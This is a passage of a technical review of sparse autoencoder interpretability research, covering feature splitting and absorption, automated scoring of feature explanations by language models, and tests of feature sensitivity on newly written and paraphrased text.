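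To find which features belong together, Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Two measures of how often features fire together separated the three groups, but similarity of direction, which reveals many cases of splitting, did not. The better known of the two is the Ising model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to fire together or separately, after allowing for how often each fires on its own.

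A test on nine features is small, but the Ising method also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which represents degrees of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to a mixture of things make the pattern less clear.

### Do larger dictionaries bring the general features back?

These findings suggest that features are products of the SAE's size and settings, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with the right number of active features recovers the most common atoms first, and that a larger SAE recovers more atoms. A large enough SAE should then contain both general features and related, narrower ones.

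They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. When they compared activations instead, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Activations are the better guide to receptive fields, but the matching rule requires a correlation of only 0.7, so a feature could count as surviving even if it had lost half of its original receptive field to absorption.

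Peng and colleagues also followed a feature for the prefix "a" through SAEs of different sizes. The table gives the share of inputs with each longer prefix on which the general feature fired:

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, the general feature mostly fails to fire on "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which now has its own feature. In the largest SAE, the general feature fires on nearly everything again, and the narrower features remain.

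Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing features to molecules made of atoms. Suppose the model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for one feature learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires on both animals. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms. The comparison also explains some polysemantic features. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers films, while the largest SAE has separate features for these three meanings.

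But size may not be the main cause. The SAEs with up to 4,096 features had 32 active at a time, the next three sizes had 64, and the two largest had 128. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features too, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is worse in SAEs with fewer active features. It also suggests that their larger SAEs had more absorption because too few features could be active at once.

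The two proofs appear to conflict because they make different assumptions. Chanin and colleagues give the general and the specific direction the same strength whenever both are present, while Peng and colleagues allow the specific one to be stronger. Suppose "starts with S" has strength 1 and "short" has strength 2. A fully absorbed "short" feature would then add the "starts with S" direction to the rebuilt vector at strength 2 instead of 1, and the general feature cannot subtract the excess because its activation cannot be negative. Absorption therefore makes the reconstruction less accurate. A strong sparsity penalty may still favor it, but it has no benefit when the SAE is free to use enough features.

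An embedding model produces one vector per text, so these results concern features of whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activity of language models next. If the theory holds there, a large enough dictionary with enough active features should contain a feature for all base64 text as well as the features for letters, digits and encoded text.

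## Explanations written and scored by language models

Larger dictionaries may recover more of a model's underlying features, but they also leave more features to explain. A person can read the passages that activate a few hundred features, but could hardly do so for 131,072. Researchers therefore use a language model to write the explanations, and the same model or another to check them.

### From passages to a score

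Researchers first used this method on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but that score reflects a neuron's strongest activations, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations.

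The pipeline for SAE features has three steps. Paulo and colleagues used these settings:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the language model and record where each feature fires.
2. Show an explainer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature fires. Markers surround the firing tokens, and a list after each passage gives their activations. The explainer replies with a short explanation.
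3. Give a scorer model the explanation and some other passages, without the activations, and have it predict where the feature fires.

One worked example in the explainer's instructions contains passages with the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked. The sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with a positive sentiment.

The scorer's only information about the feature is the explanation, so a good score is evidence that the explanation is informative. A bad score is harder to interpret because the feature may have no pattern, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or the scorer may have applied a good explanation badly. The passages may also be too short. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly on features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context.

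### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the method that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts an activation for every token in a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations:

r = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² )

Here aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and random guesses score about 0.

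Simulation often fails to detect when an explanation is too broad. The research group EleutherAI, which published an early version of the pipeline in July 2024, illustrates this with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is just "the word 'stop'". In passages that activate the feature, nearly every "stop" follows one of those two words, so the scorer marks the same tokens as it would with the correct explanation. Adding a few random passages to the test changes little, because they rarely contain "stop".

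Simulation is also expensive, since the scorer must predict the feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed several cheaper scores that treat the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. They estimate that scoring a million features with Llama costs about $5,900 with detection, $6,800 with fuzzing and $36,000 with the cheaper form of simulation.

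| Score | What the scorer predicts | A mistake that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation at every token | The explanation names the right token but leaves out the context it needs |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage | The explanation gives the right subject but the wrong token |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens are right | The explanation gives the right kind of token but leaves out the context |

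An explanation can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the highlighted verbs matched it. It scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Linking verbs occur in all sorts of passages, and the explanation is too vague to identify which ones activate the feature.

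Another explanation, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only requires identifying whether the highlighted text is part of a web address, while simulation requires predicting which part of the address activates the feature.

Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. The closer match with fuzzing makes sense, because fuzzing and simulation both test an explanation on particular tokens. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

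They also compared the scores with human judgement. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a correct description of the activating tokens. The rank correlations with these ratings were:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal (does the explanation make the passage easier to predict?) | 0.34 |
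| Embedding (are the explanation and the passage similar in meaning?) | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings, but those ratings are an imperfect standard. Raters judge whether an explanation fits a passage, so they could give the top rating to an explanation that is far too broad. For example, "the word 'stop'" fits every passage on which the "don't stop" feature fires.

To make incorrect examples for fuzzing, the pipeline highlights random tokens. EleutherAI found that its scorer did very badly at spotting these wrong highlights, even though they should be easy to reject, and suggested that the task may have been too hard for the model.

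### Which passages the explainer sees

Top-activating examples are a biased sample, so a language model that reads only those should write a biased explanation. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features, mostly from the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They showed the explainer 40 passages, which were either the strongest activations, a random sample of all activations, or a stratified sample with a fixed number from each part of the distribution.

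They then scored every explanation on 200 passages. The feature fired on 100 of these, ten from each decile (a tenth of the activations, ranked by strength), and was silent on the other 100. These are the median scores:

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
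| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations written from the strongest passages scored worst on fuzzing and detection but best on the embedding score, which agrees least with human judgment. These differences are small compared with those between features. For each kind of sample, the middle half of features had scores spanning about 0.2 on every test. Random and stratified samples did almost equally well because each decile holds the same number of activations, so a random sample of 40 will contain about four from each.

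The explanations differed more in the kinds of mistakes they produced than in their median scores. Explanations written from the strongest passages were better at ruling out passages where the feature did not fire, but they missed more of the passages where it did, especially those where it fired weakly. A test that used only strong activations would not have revealed this problem.

When given one feature's strongest passages, the explainer described the feature as representing a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given passages from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The narrow explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. Neither mentions that all these words begin with "buff", which seems to be the simplest pattern.

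For another feature, the strongest passages produced a much better explanation than a random sample did. From the strongest passages, the explainer wrote that the feature was about food, including leftovers and the pleasure of eating, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. From the random sample, it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles that often indicate "a relationship between objects or actions". This scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than chance.

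The scores show that the food explanation also fits many of this feature's weaker activations. An accuracy of 0.89 on 200 passages means 22 mistakes. Even if all 22 were on passages that activate the feature, the explanation would have been right about 78 of those 100, which came equally from all ten deciles. The pattern was therefore present across most of the activation range, but the explainer missed it among less typical examples. Paulo and colleagues warn that stratified samples can also lead to overly broad explanations.

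Other changes to the pipeline made little difference. Raising the number of passages from 10 to 40 increased the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 passages were no better than 40. Having the explainer reason step by step did not help significantly. A person's explanations of 100 features scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as Llama's. The features themselves, or what a scorer can do with a one-sentence explanation, may therefore limit the scores more than the explainer's ability does.

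### How the test set flatters an explanation

Scores also depend on the passages in the test. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, include an automated score based on detection. For each feature, the scorer reads 14 passages:

- 2 with the strongest activations
- 2 sampled with probability proportional to their activation
- 10 sampled at random.

The score is the share of the 14 passages that the scorer classifies correctly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail and uses the test on 90 SAEs. The explainer sees ten of the strongest passages and five sampled in proportion to activation, so both the explanation and the test favour strong activations.

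A rare feature is usually inactive on all ten random passages. A scorer that always predicts "inactive" is then right on 10 of 14 passages, or 71%, without reading the explanation. An explanation that covers only the two strongest passages gets 12 of 14, or 86%. Nearly all scores, from useless explanations to perfect ones, therefore fall between 71% and 100%. This narrow range may be one reason automated scores often fail to separate different SAE designs, a problem Karvonen and colleagues mention.

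This test also does little to catch explanations that are too broad. Suppose one random passage in 500 contains the word "stop". The chance that none of the ten random passages contains it is 0.998¹⁰, or 98%, so the explanation "the word 'stop'" will almost always get a perfect score. Random passages are a better test when the word is common. If a feature fires on "the" only in mathematical prose, the explanation "the word 'the'" will produce false alarms on most of the random passages.

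A test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages removes the advantage of always predicting "silent", but it makes false alarms look rarer than they are. Suppose that a scorer, given an explanation, recognises 90% of the passages on which a feature fires and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Suppose also that the feature fires on 0.1% of passages, since Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data.

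| | Balanced test | A million ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passages on which the feature fires | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, predicted correctly | 90 | 900 |
| Passages on which it is silent | 100 | 999,000 |
| Of these, false alarms | 5 | 49,950 |
| Share of predicted activations that are real | 94.7% | 1.8% |

The accuracy on the balanced test is 92.5%, which would be among the better scores in the experiments above. In ordinary text, more than 98% of the predicted activations would be wrong. In general, if the feature fires on a share b of passages, and h and f are the rates of hits and false alarms, then

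share of predicted activations that are real = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

With b at 0.1% and h at 90%, this share reaches 50% only if the false-alarm rate is about 0.09% or lower. A test with 100 silent passages cannot measure a rate that low. If the true rate were 1%, the scorer would have a 37% chance of making no false alarms on the test, even though only 8% of its predicted activations in ordinary text would be real.

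If the scorer applies the explanation correctly, the share in the last row is the feature's sensitivity. But some false alarms may be the scorer's mistakes on passages that do not fit the explanation. A scorer that made such mistakes on 5% of passages would give even a perfect explanation a very poor score on ordinary text, so a larger random sample would not show how good the explanation is without a more reliable scorer.

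Another approach is to make the test harder by choosing silent passages on which a similar feature fires, as EleutherAI suggested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 passages that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature being explained. In that paper, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral's Small 24B each write explanations and test the other's, which reduces the risk that an explanation scores well only because the model that wrote it and the model that scored it have the same biases.

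Harder passages can show that the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but they are unlike ordinary text, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how often an explanation would be wrong in practice. Absorption can also lower an explanation's score because of a gap in the feature. If a feature for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short", a passage containing "short" could be among the harder ones. The scorer would predict that the feature fires, and the test would count this against the explanation.

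### Finding the intruder

Another method needs no explanation and tests whether the passages that activate a feature resemble each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used the intruder test for this, as the Boltz-1 researchers later did. The judge must find the one passage in five that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same decile of the feature's activations, and the intruder activates other features. All five passages have highlighted tokens, but the intruder's are chosen at random.

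Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. The researchers served as the human judges and found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

On the intruder test, scores from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing. The comparison favours the intruder test because the people and the model did the same task. People generally scored higher than Claude, so the model does not seem to have relied on patterns that people cannot see.

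Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in the low deciles. This is further evidence that weak activations are not all noise.

In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature only marked the presence of one thing, passages from different deciles would look alike, and a judge could only guess. When one passage came from the lowest decile and four from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one out 51% of the time. In the reverse case, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps the strongest passage looked like the clearest example of whatever the others had in common, so the model chose a weak one instead.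 Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning.

The intruder test is less strict about multiple meanings than it may seem. Take a feature with two unrelated meanings, A and B, that are equally common in a decile. A perfect judge would do as follows:

| The four activating passages | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
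| All have the same meaning | 12.5% | 100% |
| Two have each meaning | 37.5% | 100% |
| Three have one meaning, one has the other | 50% | 50% |

In the last case, two passages differ from the rest, and the judge has to guess between them. The overall success rate is 75%, higher than the human average for real SAE features. A good score therefore shows that a feature's passages have something in common, but not that they all share the same thing. A feature that fires on a single word would also pass easily, even in a random network.

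### Separating bad explanations from bad features

A single score does not tell a researcher whether to rewrite the explanation or give up on the feature. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures to find out. Three concern when the feature fires:

- Clarity: a language model writes passages from the explanation alone. If P is the share of pairs in which such a passage has a higher activation than a passage of ordinary text, clarity is |2P − 1|.
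- Responsiveness: a language model rates ordinary passages, sampled from different activation levels, for whether they contain the concept. The calculation is the same as for clarity, with the passages that contain the concept in place of the written ones.
- Purity: this uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations occur only on the concept.

Purity is a version of specificity that does not depend on one threshold. Starting from the strongest activation, the threshold moves down step by step. At each step j, pⱼ is the share of passages above the threshold that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all passages with the concept that are above the threshold. Purity is then

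Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

A feature that fires strongly on something unrelated has low values of pⱼ at the start, so its purity is low. The fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the output.

Different problems produce different combinations of scores. One feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt", but its explanation was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the ordinary passages that activated the feature contained the word, but clarity was low because passages written about belts did not activate it. A more precise explanation would fix this. For another feature, the explanation captured the main concept but purity was low, suggesting that the feature has several meanings.

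Puri and colleagues also checked explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that an earlier project had selected for high simulation scores, and found that many had low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity, so choosing explanations by simulation score alone can favour neurons with several meanings.

These are average results for Gemma 2 2B, with explanations from two sources:

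| Features or neurons | Explanations from | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

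SAE features had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues think clarity was lower because SAE features are more specific, which makes it harder to describe them precisely enough to write text that activates them. Better prompts and cleaner data raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 for the smaller SAE, so much of the problem is in the explanations.

The larger SAE did worse on all three measures. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite with fuzzing and detection. When they went from 16,000 to 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, the median score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 for fuzzing and from 0.70 to 0.74 for detection. The models, SAEs and tests all differ. Text that activates a narrow feature is no harder to tell apart from random text than text that activates a broad one, so detection doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out the detail that makes the feature narrow. Clarity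 does penalise the omission, because the written passages will usually lack that detail.

### Explanations with several meanings

Most pipelines allow one explanation per feature, so a feature with several meanings gets an explanation that either covers only one of them or is vague enough to cover them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that gives each feature five explanations. The method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five groups by similarity of meaning, and has Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

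OpenAI had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. The sorting step always produces five groups, even for a feature with only one meaning, so PRISM measures how varied the five descriptions are by averaging the similarity between every pair. A low average suggests several meanings.

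The researchers tested the descriptions by having a language model write text for each and checking how often that text had a higher activation than control text. Guessing would give 0.5. They ran the same test with descriptions of groups of random sentences, and with descriptions that belonged to other neurons:

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
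| PRISM's | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Of random groups of sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| From other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The controls show that the descriptions contain real information. They also show that the best of five wrong descriptions scores 0.65, well above 0.5, because one of the five will often do well by luck, so the scores in the first column need to be interpreted with care.

A list of five explanations can also more easily be too broad. If each explanation wrongly predicted activation on 5% of passages where the feature is inactive, independently of the others, the list would do so on up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. PRISM also uses only the top 1% of excerpts, so it can miss a second meaning that occurs among weaker activations.

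### Bringing people back in

When language models both write and judge explanations, errors they share can go unnoticed. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets experts look for such errors across a whole SAE. They used it on 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 passages, five from each quarter of its activations, and with explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

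Three experts worked separately for about two hours each. They compared pairs of similar features, judged whether the explanations fitted the passages, and then looked for the cause of any failure. They assigned final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
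| Well-explained | The explanations capture what the passages share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The explanations leave out a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | 57 | 18 | 42 |

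All three experts blamed most failures on the SAE rather than the explainers. If they are right, better prompts would not help with most of the badly explained features. The counts for missed syntax and missed context are much less reliable, since they come from only two to six hand-labelled features per expert in each category.

To check the labels, one of the researchers categorised 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the experts' own labels and between 0.23 and 0.29 for the classifiers' labels. The classifiers may do better on other features, since the 233 included many ambiguous ones that the tool had picked out for human attention.

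Automated scores alone did poorly at recognising noise. A baseline that relied on them identified 10% of the noisy features, compared with 67% to 87% in the experts' results. It called 58% of the noisy features well-explained, but it was lenient because it accepted features with an average score above 0.35, although guessing would give 0.5.

"Noisy" may also be too harsh a label for some of these features. For instance, a feature that tracks position in a line would probably get this label. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, and those best understood through their effect on the output, might need their own category. A feature whose meaning is clear only at high activations could also look incoherent, because half of the 20 passages come from the weaker half of the activations.

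Comparing pairs of features revealed a problem that no score for a single feature would show. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". Each feature's explanation was accurate on its own, but the passages together suggested that the first feature fired on every "sta" word except "state". Twenty passages are too few to establish such an exception, and one of the experts asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature fires.

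## Tests on newly written text

A stored collection of text rarely contains the passages needed to test, for example, whether a feature fires on every "sta" word except "state". Even if both kinds of word appear, the sentences containing them differ in many other ways. A researcher can instead write two sentences that differ in one word and run both through the model.

Unlike top examples, newly written text can test whether a feature fires on text that fits the explanation but looks different from those examples, and whether it stays inactive on near misses, which resemble the top examples but lack the supposed concept. Near misses matter because automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and random text seldom reveals this (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*).

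### The code error feature

Templeton and colleagues wrote a short Python function that adds two numbers, with one variable misspelt as "rihgt". One feature of Claude 3 Sonnet fired almost continuously from the misspelling on. Several explanations could account for this, so they wrote more text to tell them apart:

| Text | Does the feature fire? | Explanation that the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
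| Similar bugs in the languages C and Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python only |
| Typos in English prose | No | Misspellings of any kind |
| Division by zero, or invalid input to a function | Yes | Misspellings in code only |

They concluded that the feature represents many kinds of errors in code. They did not claim that it covers all of them, and suspected that other features represent other kinds.

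The original bug also shows that the feature doesn't depend on words about failure, since it activates on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a function that contains no such words. The top examples suggest otherwise because, in many of them, a programmer has made code fail on purpose and chosen names that describe the failure, such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "notAValidPythonModule".

The typos in English are the only near miss in the table, and others would be informative. If a program misspells "right" as "rihgt" every time, it still runs correctly, so it should activate a feature for odd-looking code but not a feature for errors. Code that handles errors properly would be another good test, because one of the top examples opens a faulty web address and catches the resulting error.

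Templeton and colleagues used near misses more systematically on a feature for addition. It fires on the function name "bar" when "bar" adds numbers, but not when it multiplies them. It also fires when "bar" calls another function that adds, but not when that function multiplies. The name is the same in every case, so the feature cannot be responding to the name alone. A stored collection would almost never contain such closely matched programs.

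### Measuring sensitivity

A few hand-written probes can rule out explanations, but they cannot show how often a feature fires when it should. Tian and colleagues measured this for thousands of features, using text written from a feature's examples instead of its explanation:

1. Run 2 million tokens through the language model and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample that favours strong activations.
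2. Cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the firing token, and mark the tokens that activate the feature.
3. Have OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages that keep what the examples share and vary only in the ways that the examples vary.
4. Run the new passages through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

Giving GPT-4.1-mini an explanation as well made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

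The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of the shortened versions. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24.

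With ten passages per feature, some low scores will be due to chance. If all 1,347 features fired on 80% of similar text, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less. But chance cannot explain the lowest scores, because only about one such feature in 13,000 would score 0.2 or less. So at least a small share of features with good explanations do not fire on most text that resembles their own examples.

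That conclusion depends on whether the new passages really resemble the examples. To check, people compared 102 passages with a feature's examples, without knowing where each passage came from:

| Passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one passage "unrelated" |
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
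| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The passages that failed therefore looked almost as good as real examples to a human reader. GPT-4.1-mini also had not simply copied the examples. A new passage shared a run of five or more tokens with an example 3.1% of the time, while two real examples shared one 3.7% of the time.

### Sensitivity falls in larger SAEs

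Tian and colleagues then compared 29 SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Features in the largest SAEs failed to fire on similar text about twice as often. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire.

Sensitivity also fell as size increased among smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Absorption could be one cause, but the decline also occurred in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to prevent absorption.

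These averages leave out 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest ones, because those features failed the requirement to fire on their own shortened examples. Some of them probably need more than ten tokens of context, and nobody knows how they would score on longer passages. The trend held when the researchers made the requirement stricter or looser.

### When the new text misses the pattern

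A low score may be due to a flaw in the new text, because the writer, whether a person or a model, can only reproduce patterns that it notices. For example, if a feature depends on how the tokenizer splits a word, a new passage could lack that pattern, and human readers checking the passage would miss the problem because they see the same surface text as the writer.

Some failures had a simpler cause in the new text. About 30% of the passages had five or fewer tokens before the word that should have activated the feature, and these passages failed more often than the rest. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero even though their explanations scored above 0.9. For three of them, the cause may be that the new passages began with the target word, so the model had no context before it.

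Comparing the new passages that activated the feature with those that did not can help explain a low score. The two groups may differ consistently. For example, a feature labelled "belt" might activate on idioms but not on passages about leather belts. A second set of passages can then test a narrower explanation. If there is no consistent difference, the feature is more likely to be unreliable.

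Puri and colleagues chose not to have a language model write text that lacks a concept, because the instruction itself could bias the result, much as telling people not to think about pink elephants makes them think about pink elephants. Their clarity score uses ordinary text instead, which avoids this bias but contains few near misses. They also note that many earlier tests used only 5 to 20 written passages, often with rigid sentence patterns that suit particular words better than abstract concepts.

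### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

A writer has less freedom when paraphrasing a text than when writing a new one. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase texts and checked the results by hand. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on the paraphrase, given that it fires on the original.

They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small and grouped the features by how often they fire. As the SAE grew from 3,072 features with 32 active at a time to 12,288 with 128 active, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common features it only fell from 0.998 to 0.956. (An appendix gives 0.454 instead of 0.585 for what appear to be the same SAEs, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than the exact values.)

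To separate the two causes, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of k, the number of features that TopK selects. These are the average sensitivities of rare features:

| What varies | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Features in the SAE (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

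Sensitivity fell as k rose and hardly changed with size. A larger k also improved the SAE's reconstruction of activation vectors, so a researcher who chose k only by reconstruction accuracy would pick the value with the least reliable rare features.

The explanation lies in how TopK selects features. Let aᵢ(x) be the value that the encoder computes for feature i, and c(x) the highest value among the features that it does not select. The margin of a selected feature is

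mᵢ(x) = aᵢ(x) − c(x)

A feature drops out when rewording lowers its margin by more than mᵢ(x). In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last place that TopK selected, on the text "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language". Its margin was 0.022. A paraphrase that called BIGBANG a musical group that surpasses language barriers kept the meaning, but other features now scored slightly higher, and the rare feature fell to 155th.

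Rare features are often this close to the cutoff. When the researchers divided all selected features into eight equal groups by margin, 94% of the group nearest the cutoff dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6% of the group farthest from it. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where each feature has its own threshold, the rate similarly fell from 62% in the nearest group to 1.5% in the farthest.

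However, small random changes cannot fully explain why these features dropped out. If rewording were as likely to raise a feature's margin as to lower it, a feature just above the cutoff would drop out about half the time, but the actual rate was 94%. Many of these features probably passed the cutoff because of the original wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may represent wording, in which case they *should* stop firing when the wording changes.

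Two details of the method limit how far the results apply. "Rare" means firing on between 0.5% and 5% of activity vectors. Roughly three quarters of the features in the largest SAE fired on less than 0.5%, and the averages exclude them. The researchers also gave the SAE the average of the activity vectors for all the tokens in a text, although they had trained it on vectors for individual tokens. A feature that fires on the relevant word might therefore be silent on the average.

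Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect of k: features were more sensitive in SAEs that allowed more of them to be active at once. The results may differ because the studies count different activations. Tian and colleagues mostly imitate texts that activate a feature strongly, and a strong activation is more likely to remain when the SAE selects more features. Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the weak ones that a larger k adds, and weak activations are the easiest to lose.

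### A repair for the cutoff problem

Huang and colleagues also tried to train more reliable SAEs. For each feature i that fires on a text, they add a penalty to the loss if the feature does not stay ahead of its competitors on the paraphrase x′:

penalty = λ · max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

B(x′) is a kind of average of the values of the eight features just below the cutoff, γ is the lead the feature should have, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On 1,712 paraphrases not used in designing the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error rose by less than 1%.

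A more obvious fix, widening the gap at the cutoff for every text, halved the share of texts with a very small gap, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less sensitive. Keeping the right features selected evidently matters more than the size of the gap.

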